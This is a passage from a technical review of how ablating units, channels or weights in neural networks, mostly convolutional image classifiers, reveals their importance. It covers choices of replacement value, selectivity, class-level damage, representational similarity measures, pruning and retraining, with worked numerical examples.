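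All five methods delete everything, because the new value does not depend on the image. Any difference between them must therefore come from spoofing. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by choosing the constant

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(M(x, a), M(x))

where M(x) is the intact network's output for input x, and M(x, a) is its output with the unit fixed at a. No other replacement that ignores the image can do less damage on average. The expected loss from a random value is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

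Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2-small, a language model, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. They argue that most of what the older methods measured was spoofing.

Zero ablation did worst in that comparison, which fits a common criticism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling because every replacement is then a value the network really produces. It also points out that mean ablation uses the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many activations.

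Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, clamping growing numbers of channels to their means was significantly more damaging than clamping them to zero, even with a separate mean for each position in the feature map. One plausible reason is that ReLU makes zero a very common activation. Suppose a channel outputs 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the tenth. Its mean is 1, so mean ablation changes its output on every image, while zero ablation changes it only on the tenth. Resampling also usually gives 0, but one time in ten it gives 10, usually for an image where the channel's real output is 0.

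The best value to substitute for a unit's activations depends on how those activations are distributed, so a result from a language model may not carry over to a ReLU network. In the ablated layer itself, CKA can't distinguish zero ablation from mean ablation, because both make the unit's columns in the activation matrix constant and centring removes constants. The two methods can give different CKA values only in later layers, which receive different inputs.

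### Removing more and more units

Removing a single unit shows whether the network can do without it when all the others remain. To measure how much a network depends on its units overall, Morcos and colleagues removed more and more of them in random order and plotted the remaining accuracy. This cumulative ablation curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. They repeated the procedure with ten random orders because a single order might remove an important unit early.

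The area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of units removed summarises the decline in accuracy as one number. Suppose a network has 100% accuracy when intact, and 95%, 80%, 40% and 10% after losing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its units. With straight lines between the points, the area is 0.675 out of 1. If the three middle values were 60%, 25% and 12% instead, the area would be 0.38.

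Morcos and colleagues used these curves to compare networks that had learned real patterns with networks that had memorised their training images. They forced memorisation by shuffling some of the labels, and measured accuracy on the training images because learning shuffled labels doesn't help a network classify new images. They used a fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the last two, they removed channels only from the final three layers.

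Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner as units were removed, although shuffling more of the labels did not always make the loss come earlier. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to every unit at once, so their fragility isn't limited to the removal of whole units. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising images one by one takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, which makes a randomly chosen unit more likely to matter.

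The same relation appeared without shuffled labels. The researchers trained 200 networks with the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the random initialization, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across all 200, however, the area under the ablation curve seemed to shift abruptly between groups of networks, and the researchers suspected that training had led to only a few kinds of solution.

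In a further test with 192 CIFAR-10 networks and 96 combinations of training settings, the area had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy. The researchers repeatedly drew 48 combinations at random and chose the one with the largest area. This choice was among the five most accurate 83% of the time, but was the most accurate only 13% of the time. An ablation curve can therefore help screen networks without test images, at least on a simple data set.

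Dropout, a training method that silences a random fraction of units at each step, does not necessarily prevent this fragility, because a memorising network can copy information into just enough units to survive the loss of that fraction. In the MNIST experiments, networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels withstood ablation up to roughly the dropout fraction, then lost accuracy quickly. Networks trained on the correct labels withstood ablation much better. Batch normalisation made convolutional networks considerably more robust to cumulative ablation.

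### The selectivity index and the case against selective units

Researchers who study single units have often looked for ones that respond to a recognisable category, on the assumption that such units are important. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a selectivity index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A convolutional channel's activation is its average over all positions. A channel that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the average response is the same for every class and 1 if the unit responds to only one.

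A unit can be informative and still have a low score. A channel that outputs 1 for five of ten classes and 0 for the others divides the classes perfectly into two halves, but its μ_rest is 4/9, so it scores only 0.38. The researchers therefore repeated their tests with mutual information, which also counts information about several classes, and got similar results.

Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's importance by how much its removal increased the loss on test images. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance in the ImageNet network as well. Batch normalisation, which made networks more robust, also made their channels less selective. They concluded that highly selective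 units may be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how a network works.

The correlation of −0.428 is calculated across channels from all layers. Selectivity rises with depth in these networks, while ablations in early layers do the most damage. These trends would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within every layer. When the researchers analysed the layers separately, most of the negative correlation came from the early ones, and later layers showed none. The result therefore does not show that selective channels near the output are harmful.

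### Small overall losses can hide large ones

Zhou and colleagues argued that overall accuracy was the wrong measure of a specialised unit's importance. They removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet or on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and recorded the loss of accuracy for each class.

One AlexNet channel responded strongly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. An average loss of 0.2 points over 365 equally common classes is about 73 points in total, and those two classes account for about half of it. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

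Such losses were common. For more than half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, even though no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Removing random directions in the same activation space produced smaller maximum losses. This comparison is needed because the largest of 365 noisy class differences will be above zero even for a useless channel.

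The effect was larger when several channels were removed to hurt one class. Each step of the search removed whichever channel lowered that class's accuracy most. Removing five channels lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of randomly chosen channels made almost no difference. Such a search tends to pick channels that happen to look important on the images used to choose them, so it is best to measure the final drop in accuracy on other images.

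This analysis confirmed that selective channels matter less than others for overall accuracy. But removing a more selective channel tended to cause a larger loss for the class that suffered most. The sum of the absolute values of a channel's weights predicted both kinds of loss. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on three networks to predict from a channel's properties which class would suffer most, then applied it to two other networks. It was right for about 39% of channels, far better than guessing among 365 classes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, note that the most damaged class is not always the one the channel responds to most.

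The two studies are therefore compatible. If a channel is nearly inactive for most classes, setting it to zero changes little for them, so removing it reduces overall accuracy only slightly. It can still be important for the few classes that activate it.

### Training networks with more or less selectivity

Neither study could show whether a network needs selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation damages a network whose other weights developed alongside the missing unit. It can't reveal how well the network would have done if it had never learned such a unit. They therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

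loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They averaged the index within each convolutional layer and then across layers, excluding the output layer because it has to be selective. The table shows the results of reducing selectivity. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
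|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Up from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No clear change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | No clear change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | About 2 points lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | About 1 point lower |

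Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. In the ResNet-18, even the smallest increase tested reduced it significantly, and the strongest setting brought it down to about 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty by spreading a selective signal over several channels, so that no single channel looked selective but a weighted sum of them was. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this with CCA, which is unaffected by such mixing, and found that the penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from one another. They also searched for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity, and these became less selective as the penalty grew. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum selectivity hardly changed, so some class-selective directions near the output seem hard to avoid.

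These experiments show that a network can reach good accuracy with very little selectivity in single channels, but they don't show that ordinary networks leave their selective channels unused. A network that has learned to use a bed channel may fail to recognise bedrooms when that channel is removed, even if it could have learned another way to recognise them had it been trained without the channel.

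The effect of suppressing class selectivity also depends on when in training the suppression starts. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity as ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. It rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs in the first three of the network's four stages but stayed high in the last. When they penalised selectivity in the first three stages from the beginning, the network learned much less well. Starting the same strong penalty after one epoch did little harm.

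Ranadive and colleagues also removed channels from the fully trained networks, starting with the most selective. In the first three stages, this did less damage than removing channels in random order, but in the last stage it did more. They conclude that selective channels in the earlier stages are largely left over from a period when the network needed them. Ablating the finished network can't reveal that earlier role.

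### Lesions of face, body, scene and word units

Work on the visual cortex offers another way to choose groups of units. Some regions of the human brain respond much more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to other things, and damage to them can selectively impair recognition. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) looked for similar groups in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. The network was trained to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph while keeping the output dimensions as independent as possible.

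They identified the units using the kind of images and statistical tests that neuroscientists use to locate these brain regions. In the first fully connected layer, 36% of units were selective for one of the four categories, compared with 15% before training. They then trained a linear classifier to predict which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes an image belonged to, using the network's second-to-last layer. With the network intact, the correct class was among the classifier's top five predictions 61.5% of the time, averaged over classes.

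For each category, Prince and colleagues set all the units selective for that category to zero in every layer and measured the change in accuracy for each class. Removing face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53 points on the ten classes it affected most, while removing scene units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2 points. The researchers chose the ten classes using one set of images and measured the damage on another, so the figures are not just a result of picking the worst cases.

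ImageNet has no class called "face", but many of its photographs contain faces. Removing face units mainly affected breeds of dog and objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts. Removing word units made the network worse at recognizing padlocks, dust jackets and insects. The more strongly a class had activated a group of units, the more its accuracy tended to fall when they were removed, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no such relation.

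The lesions support the view that selective units have specialised functions, and show that this specialisation can develop without labels. Because they removed large groups of similar units, they don't test whether any single unit is indispensable. Activation also accounts for only about a third of the variation in damage between classes (r = −0.57, r² = 0.32).

### Ranking channels by contribution

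Activation is an imperfect guide because a channel can respond strongly to an image and have little effect on the answer, or even count against it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, rank channels by their contribution to the output instead. The simplest version multiplies a unit's activation h by the gradient, the rate at which the output score y changes with h:

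contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

A unit with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0 contributes nothing, while one with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 3 contributes 3. A negative gradient means that the unit lowers the score. If the score changed linearly as a unit's activation went to zero, the unit's contribution would equal the score lost in a zero ablation. Since networks are not linear, Melander and colleagues mainly used a version that averages the gradients over ten steps between a baseline image and the real one.

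They computed these contributions for every channel in selected blocks of a ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each image with only a few active components, to find groups of channels whose positive contributions tended to occur together. For each class, they took the most closely associated group and either removed that group's main channels or kept only those.

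For the "black widow" class, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that spider and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise little other than black widows. Across classes, eliminating recognition of a class took fewer channels when the researchers grouped channels by contribution rather than by activation. This is good evidence that contributions are better for choosing which channels to remove, as expected, since the contribution score approximates the effect of removal.

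### Ranking channels by the image region they depict

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) ranks channels by image content. The method sends one channel's activations backwards through the network's derivatives, with learned corrections to their scale, to produce a picture of what the channel represents. In deep layers, these pictures usually show the whole scene, but channels differ in which parts they emphasise.

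To test whether the emphasis matters, Shu measured how much of each channel's picture fell on the tail of one Birman cat and used this to rank the channels. The same ranking then determined the order of removal for every test image of a Birman. After the removal of 70% of the channels, the average probability that the network gave to "Birman" was:

| Channels removed first | Probability of "Birman" |
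|---|---|
| Those that emphasise the tail most | 0.61 |
| Random order | 0.83 |
| Those that emphasise the tail least | 0.88 |

The order of removal clearly made a difference, although a test on one body part of one breed can't show how widely the method works. Even in the most damaging order, the network still favoured the right answer after losing 70% of the channels.

In a second experiment, Shu kept only 10% of the channels in the last layer of a ConvNeXt and trained a new linear classifier on them. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%. With 2% of the channels, it was 82.2% when Shu favoured channels that varied strongly and did not duplicate one another, and 80.7% with random selection. This shows that most channels carry information that is also available elsewhere in the layer, but the original network might not have stayed accurate after the same removals, because the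 new classifier was trained on the channels that remained.

### What an accuracy drop says about a unit

Redundancy makes a small drop in accuracy after ablation hard to interpret. Suppose two units both output 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the network answers "cat" whenever their sum is above 0.5. Removing either unit has no effect, because the other still brings the sum to 1 for cats. Removing both makes the network label every cat a dog, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 50% on a test set with equal numbers of each. Both units would look useless if ablated one at a time, while in a cumulative ablation the whole loss would appear when the second unit was removed. Averaging over both removal orders attributes a loss of 25 percentage points to each unit.

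Redundancy could also explain why studies of selectivity disagree. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues confirmed in 2018 that a unit's selectivity does not predict the damage from removing it alone, but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when they removed units cumulatively.

Melander and colleagues' contributions do not solve this problem on their own, because they also depend on what the other channels are doing. A direct approach is to measure how easily a channel's neighbours could replace it. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, score the overlap between channel i and the others in its layer as

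overlap = average over j of −½ log(1 − ρ_ij²)

where ρ_ij is the correlation between channels i and j. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.14 to the sum behind this average and one of 0.9 adds 0.83, so near-duplicates count most. A second score applies the same formula to the correlation between the channel and the network's margin, the gap between its score for the right class and its highest score for any other.

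In ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 networks trained on CIFAR-100, how much information a channel carried about the margin was almost unrelated to how much of its input's variation it passed on (the average rank correlation within a layer was 0.01). Safaai and colleagues then pruned the networks to the same amount of computation using different scores. Scores based on a channel's input and its overlap with its neighbours more reliably predicted which channels could be removed than scores based on the task did. In VGG-16, though, the size of the weights was still the best single predictor. The overlap score is limited because it compares channels in pairs, whereas in deeper layers a channel's substitute is more often a combination of several others than one near-duplicate.

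A large drop in accuracy is therefore more informative than a small one, because it shows that the trained network depends on the unit, provided that the drop doesn't come mainly from an unsuitable choice of value to replace the unit's output. A small drop shows only that the network can classify those images nearly as well without the unit while the other units remain. Before calling the unit unimportant, a researcher would need to check the drop in accuracy for each class and remove the unit together with those most likely to compensate for it. Even then, the result would apply only to that trained network, since another could have learned to classify the same images without a similar unit.

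## How removing units changes the later layers

Researchers can see how an ablation affects later layers by running the same images through the intact and ablated networks and comparing the two versions of each layer. Few studies have done this in convolutional networks, so much of the evidence comes from related experiments on pruning, retraining after damage, and changing activations directly.

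### Two ablations of the two-unit example

In the example with two cats and two dogs, the class unit and the detail unit vary equally in layer 1. Layer 2 doubles the class unit's output, and a third layer can double it again. If an experimenter sets one of the two units in layer 1 to zero, the matching unit in every later layer also outputs zero.

The two units are uncorrelated, so the CKA between an intact layer and its ablated version depends only on their variances:

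CKA = √(1 − v_j² / Σ_i v_i²)

where v_i is the variance of unit i and j is the unit that the experimenter removed. In layer 1 both variances are 1, which gives √(1 − 1/2) = 0.707 whichever unit goes. In layer 2 they are 4 and 1, so the score is √(1 − 1/17) = 0.970 without the detail unit and √(1 − 16/17) = 0.243 without the class unit.

| Unit removed | Layer | CKA with the intact layer | Displacement, angular CKA (radians) | Displacement, Procrustes distance |
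|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1 | 0.707 | 0.785 | 2 |
| Detail | 2 | 0.970 | 0.245 | 2 |
| Detail | 3 | 0.998 | 0.062 | 2 |
| Class | 1 | 0.707 | 0.785 | 2 |
| Class | 2 | 0.243 | 1.326 | 4 |
| Class | 3 | 0.062 | 1.508 | 8 |

Removing the detail unit changes layer 1 as much as removing the class unit does, but the later layers shrink the first change and amplify the second. The two ablations would therefore look equally damaging if we compared only layer 1. If the network labels an image "cat" whenever layer 2's class unit is above 2, removing layer 1's detail unit changes no labels, while removing its class unit makes the network label every cat as a dog.

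The damping is relative to the size of the representation. Removing the detail unit produces a Procrustes distance, which takes account of size, of 2 in every layer. The effect on CKA shrinks from layer to layer because the rest of the representation grows while this gap stays the same. Mean CCA would be 1 in every layer for both ablations, and so would detect neither, because once the silent unit is left out of the calculation, the surviving unit correlates perfectly with its intact version.

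Under angular CKA, the step from layer 1 to layer 2 is 0.54 radians in the intact network and zero in both ablated networks. With only one unit left, each layer arranges the images along a line, and angular CKA ignores the line's length. Under Procrustes distance, the step is 2 in the intact network and remains 2 without the detail unit, because layer 2 still doubles the class unit. It falls to 0 without the class unit. So a step of zero under angular CKA does not prove that the later layer has stopped changing the representation.

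A layer can also amplify a unit that has no effect on the labels. If layer 2 had doubled the detail unit instead, removing that unit would shift layer 2's representation by 1.326 radians without changing any labels.

*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) sorted channels in image-denoising networks into two groups by the sign of an effect size, d, and ablated each group. Removing the 84 channels with clearly negative values, which the paper calls suppressors, reduced the signal reaching later layers by 36% on average, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval from 20% to 144%). Removing the positive group had no reliable effect at any of the thresholds tested for d. Group size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the groups had 186 and 155 channels at the lowest threshold.

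### Half a layer removed from three small networks

Meyes and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2020. They trained the same network design separately on MNIST, on the handwritten Japanese characters of Kuzushiji-MNIST (KMNIST) and on Fashion-MNIST. It has three convolutional layers, each with 64 filters of 5×5 weights and a max-pooling step, followed by two fully connected layers of 512 units each and an output of ten class scores. The three networks labelled 99.0%, 95.3% and 91.2% of their test images correctly.

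The researchers zeroed the weights and biases of 10% to 50% of the units in one layer at a time. The smaller ablations changed accuracy only slightly, so they focused on 50%. They averaged the loss for each class over 100 random choices of units.

Removing units reduced accuracy much more for some classes than for others. In the MNIST network, sevens lost the most accuracy and threes the least, although the two digits are equally well separated in a map of the raw images. The network may use more of its units for sevens, or it may represent threes more redundantly. Classes that were harder for the intact network to classify also tended to lose more accuracy, but the evidence is weak because each network has only ten classes. The rank correlations were 0.60 for KMNIST, 0.48 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.26 for MNIST, and none was statistically significant.

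Meyes and colleagues ablated half of the first convolutional layer in the KMNIST network and drew a UMAP map of every layer. Accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points for one class and by only 0.4 for another. The neighbourhood hit, their measure of class separation, barely changed in any layer before the output. In the output layer, the images that the network misclassified only after ablation no longer formed separate clusters.

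The maps also showed a change in the class whose accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. KMNIST classes often contain several quite different characters for the same sound. The intact network gathered this class into a single cluster by the output, but the ablated network did not.

Meyes and colleagues suggest that the ablation distorted the badly affected class early on and that the distortion grew from layer to layer, as it does for the class unit in the example. But an ablation can also cause errors without mixing the classes, because later layers keep weights that suit the old activations. Suppose cats score 4 and dogs score 0, and the network classifies an image as a cat if its score is above 2. If the ablation removes a channel that used to add 3 to every image's score, cats score 1 and dogs −3. The classes are still 4 apart, and both CKA and the neighbourhood hit are unchanged, but the network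 now classifies every image as a dog. A linear probe trained on the ablated layers would distinguish the two explanations, because it could move the threshold.

### How far the maps can be trusted

A neighbourhood hit that hardly changes is weaker evidence than it appears, because the score averages over all ten classes. A loss of 30.9 points in one class involves only about 3% of the test images. Even if each of those images lost all its neighbours of the same class, the score would fall by about three points, plus a little more because the scores of their new neighbours would also drop. Separate scores for each class would be much more sensitive.

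The researchers also computed the neighbourhood hit from two-dimensional maps with a shared starting layout, which makes the intact and ablated maps look more alike. The score could have changed by a larger or smaller amount in the full activation space.

The study did not include a matched control, such as a disturbance of the same size at the same layer but unrelated to what the removed channels computed. The 100 random choices of units show how much the loss of accuracy varies, but each map shows only one of these choices. Without a control, it is unclear whether the badly affected class depended on those particular channels or was just the class closest to a decision boundary.

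There is also an inconsistency in how the paper counts neurons. It says that removing a filter ablates 5×5 neurons, which is the number of weights in one slice of the filter, not the number of outputs. Its total of 17,280 neurons per network implies something else:

14×14×64 + 7×7×64 + 3×3×64 + 512 + 512 = 17,280

These are the sizes of the feature maps after pooling, so each channel of the first convolutional layer has 196 values. Removing half the layer silences 6,272 values. It would silence 800 if each filter had 25 neurons.

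How neurons are counted doesn't affect the accuracy results, because the researchers removed whole filters. But it does matter where they mapped neurons instead of images and coloured them by the class whose accuracy fell most after ablation. In the Fashion-MNIST network, almost three times as many neurons mainly affected trousers as mainly affected pullovers. The first convolutional layer contains 73% of the neurons counted, so a few of its channels could account for much of that difference. Counting each channel once would make the comparison fairer.

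### Which images an ablation affects

The damage from an ablation often falls on images that resemble one another. In 2019, Meyes and colleagues removed single units from a 30-unit MNIST network and marked the digits it then misclassified on a t-SNE map of the raw images. Removing the most important unit lowered accuracy by more than 80 percentage points on each of the digits one, four, seven and nine, by about 30 on each of six and eight, and by less than 10 on each of the others. Most of the errors lay close together on the map, which suggests that the unit responded to a shape that several digits share.

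Removing another unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7. Meyes and colleagues think the network had learned to get many other digits right even though this meant getting a few fives wrong.

They also removed units in pairs. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two single ablations added together, as redundancy would predict. After losing one pair, the network misclassified more than half the images of a digit that it had labelled correctly after losing either unit alone. The displacements from single ablations therefore can't simply be added to predict the effect of removing several units at once.

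### Replacing one region at successive depths

An experimenter can also remove one part of the image from a layer while leaving all its channels in place. Wang and Lu (2026) did this in *Inference Dynamics* to find out how long a visual cue stays where it entered the network. They used image sets with misleading cues, such as photographs of birds in which the background (land or water) usually matches the type of bird. They made a copy of each image without the cue, ran both versions through the network, and replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time. This is a form of resample ablation in which the replacement comes from a closely matched image.

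Two numbers describe each layer. Locality is the share of the total difference between the two versions that lies within the cue's original location. The other number, which Wang and Lu call withdrawability, is the share of the cue's effect on the output that the replacement removes:

W = (z − z_replaced) / (z − z_without)

Here z is the score of the predicted class for the original image, z_without is its score for the copy, and z_replaced is its score after the replacement. If the scores are 8, 3 and 4, the replacement has removed (8 − 4)/(8 − 3) = 80% of the effect.

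Locality fell first, as the difference spread across the feature map. For several more layers, replacing the original location still removed most of the cue's effect. Deeper in the network, withdrawability also fell and stayed low. The same local ablation can therefore change the answer in one layer and do almost nothing a few layers later, even though the network still relies on the cue. Wang and Lu conclude only that the original location no longer controls the effect. Replacing the whole layer would still remove it, at least in a network without skip connections around that layer.

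### Removing weights instead of units

Pruning studies provide more CKA scores for damaged networks than ablation studies do. In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) removed increasing shares of the smallest weights from ResNets, vision transformers and the image-processing parts of vision-language models, and compared each pruned model with its original. They used 2,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet models. CKA often stayed above 0.8 after 40% of the weights were removed. Accuracy fell faster than CKA, most sharply in the transformers.

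Removing weights differs from removing units. A channel that loses 40% of its weights usually still responds to the image, and the smallest weights contribute least to its response. Ablating 40% of the channels would silence those channels completely. Sirikova and Chan did not test removing whole channels, and they acknowledge that it might give different results.

They conclude that pruning affects a model's representation less than its accuracy, but CKA and accuracy are not on comparable scales. A CKA of 0.8 corresponds to a displacement of 0.64 radians, more than three times the step between two layers that score 0.98, so by that standard the pruned representation has moved a long way. CKA can also stay high when a few strong directions remain and many weak ones change. And if the score comes from the ordinary estimator, 2,000 images are too few for wide layers, because two unrelated layers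 with 2,048 columns each would score about 0.5.

In older work, researchers retrained the network after pruning and then compared it with the original layer by layer. Zullich, Pellegrino and Medvet (2020) made this comparison using canonical correlation in *On the Similarity between Hidden Layers*. They found that the first convolutional layers and the fully connected layer stayed similar to the originals, while the layers in between differed markedly. They suggested that the fully connected layers act as pivots, restoring a similar arrangement of the images after the middle layers have changed.

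The dip in the middle depends on the measure. Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with more networks and image sets in *Investigating Similarity Metrics for Convolutional Neural Networks*. In each of 20 rounds, they removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and retrained, which left about 1.5% at the end. SVCCA gave results comparable to their earlier ones, but some newer measures gave similar scores at every depth, as if pruning had changed no layer much. The newer measures were CKA and normalised Bures similarity, which for linear kernels equals the cosine of the Procrustes angle.

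The disagreement may arise because SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction it keeps, while the other two give more weight to strong directions. The middle layers may have kept their strong directions and replaced many of their weak ones. Comparing the layers again after removing the strongest directions from both would test this.

### What retraining repairs

Retraining a network after an ablation shows how much the remaining parts can compensate. In the 2019 study, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of similar filters from each convolutional layer of a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, which had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Removing 10% of the filters did the most harm in layers 33 and 46. Their numbering seems to include normalisation, ReLU and pooling layers, which would make these the 11th and 15th of the 16 convolutional layers. When they removed 25%, several earlier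 layers were also sensitive, but another late layer was hardly affected.

The researchers then froze every layer before the damaged one and retrained the rest. When they had removed 25% of the filters in either of the two sensitive layers, one epoch of retraining brought top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) to within one point of its original value. In the later of the two layers, the initial drop in accuracy varied by up to 30 points depending on which filters were removed, but this did not significantly affect the recovery.

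They also alternated between removing a random 25% of the layer's filters and retraining the network. A round could select filters that were already gone, so six rounds would remove about 82% on average. With roughly 80% of the filters gone, the network still recovered to within four points.

The earlier layers could not change, so the damaged layer must still have received the information needed to classify most images. Part of the original loss probably came from later layers that no longer suited their input. The experiment can't show how much, because the surviving filters in the damaged layer could also learn new patterns. Retraining only the layers after the damaged layer would separate the two kinds of repair.

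Meyes and colleagues measured only accuracy, which can recover even when the original representation does not. Blakeney, Yan and Zong (*Is Pruning Compression?*, 2020) used SVCCA to track how representations in ResNets and VGGs changed as the networks recovered from pruning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The more weights they removed, the less the retrained layers resembled the originals, even where accuracy was similar. The first two convolutional layers of the VGGs stayed close to their original state at every level of pruning.

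Blakeney and colleagues also compared the layers of a ResNet during retraining with their state just after pruning removed 90% of the weights. The layers near the output changed fastest and settled first, and the change then spread back towards the input, whereas in ordinary training the early layers settle first. One explanation is that the early layers of a pruned network still work fairly well, while the late layers receive the accumulated errors of all the layers before them. SVCCA may exaggerate these changes, for the same reason that it may exaggerate the dip in the middle layers.

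### Adding noise to the geometry

An ablation changes many properties of a representation at once, which makes it hard to know which change causes the errors. Two studies from 2026 tried to alter one property deliberately. Yadav added random noise to the activations just before the classifier in three networks trained on CIFAR-10, and measured effective dimension and accuracy. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network in which each layer of a block receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in that block. The strongest noise had these effects:

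| Network | Accuracy without noise | Increase in effective dimension | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 219 | 1.5 points |
| ResNet-34 | 85.9% | 217 | 1.7 points |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.4% | 666 | 75.7 points |

Across all networks and noise levels, the change in effective dimension had a correlation of −0.94 with the change in accuracy. Yadav takes this as evidence that the change in geometry causes the errors.

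The pooled figure depends heavily on DenseNet, which accounts for nearly all the variation in accuracy. Neither ResNet ever lost more than 1.7 points. If DenseNet had lost accuracy at the same rate per added dimension as ResNet-18, it would have lost about 4.6 points instead of 75.7. Yadav attributes the collapse to noise spreading through DenseNet's many connections, but the noise enters after those connections, just before the classifier, so the collapse still needs an explanation.

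ResNet-18 does show a strong correlation on its own, −0.94 for Gaussian noise, but over losses of less than one point. A high correlation is also easy to get in such an experiment, because more noise raises the effective dimension and lowers accuracy whether or not one causes the other. A better test is to compare different kinds of noise that raise the dimension by about the same amount. Yadav's results for ResNet-18 allow this:

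| Kind of noise | Increase in effective dimension | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 41.9 | 0.43 points |
| Salt-and-pepper (random activations set to extremes) | 44.2 | 0.41 points |
| Gaussian | 46.3 | 0.49 points |
| Dropout (random activations set to zero) | 41.5 | 0.86 points |

Dropout, the kind of noise most like ablation, did about twice as much damage as the other kinds for the same change in effective dimension. The differences are small, but larger than the 0.14 points separating two runs with the same Gaussian noise. Effective dimension evidently doesn't capture everything that affects the classifier.

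Yadav also lowered the effective dimension by keeping only the strongest principal components. With nine components, none of the three networks lost more than 0.15 points of accuracy. With eight, they lost between 2.1 and 3.2. In ResNet-18, dropping the ninth component lowered the effective dimension by only 0.7 but reduced accuracy more than noise that raised the dimension by 219. This is probably because the centres of ten classes span nine directions, so removing the ninth brings some classes closer together. Accuracy therefore depends much more on which directions an intervention affects than on how far it changes the dimension. Accuracy stayed level at best after the projection, so the experiment doesn't show that a lower dimension helps, although Yadav describes the projection as an improvement in geometry.

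### Editing the angle between two kinds of information

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled the geometry more closely in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*. They showed 12 pretrained networks, five of them convolutional, images of black and white dots that varied in the total number of dots and in the proportion that were white. For each quantity, they averaged the activations over the other and used principal component analysis to find the one or two directions along which the averages varied most. They then edited the activations without changing the images or the weights.

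One edit changed the angle between the number directions and the proportion directions by up to 15° either way. It left almost unchanged how much the responses to different combinations of number and proportion overlapped. The other edit kept the angle and changed the overlap, by spreading the responses around the average for each combination or drawing them in:

x_new = x + (a − 1)QQᵀ(x − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average response to combination c, the columns of Q span the number and proportion directions, and a sets the spread. With a = 2, every response moves twice as far from its average within those directions.

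After each edit, Cho and colleagues trained new linear decoders to read the two quantities. They also ablated the directions of one quantity, replacing the activity along them with its mean, and measured how much worse a fixed decoder became at reading the other. As a control, they ablated the same number of random directions.

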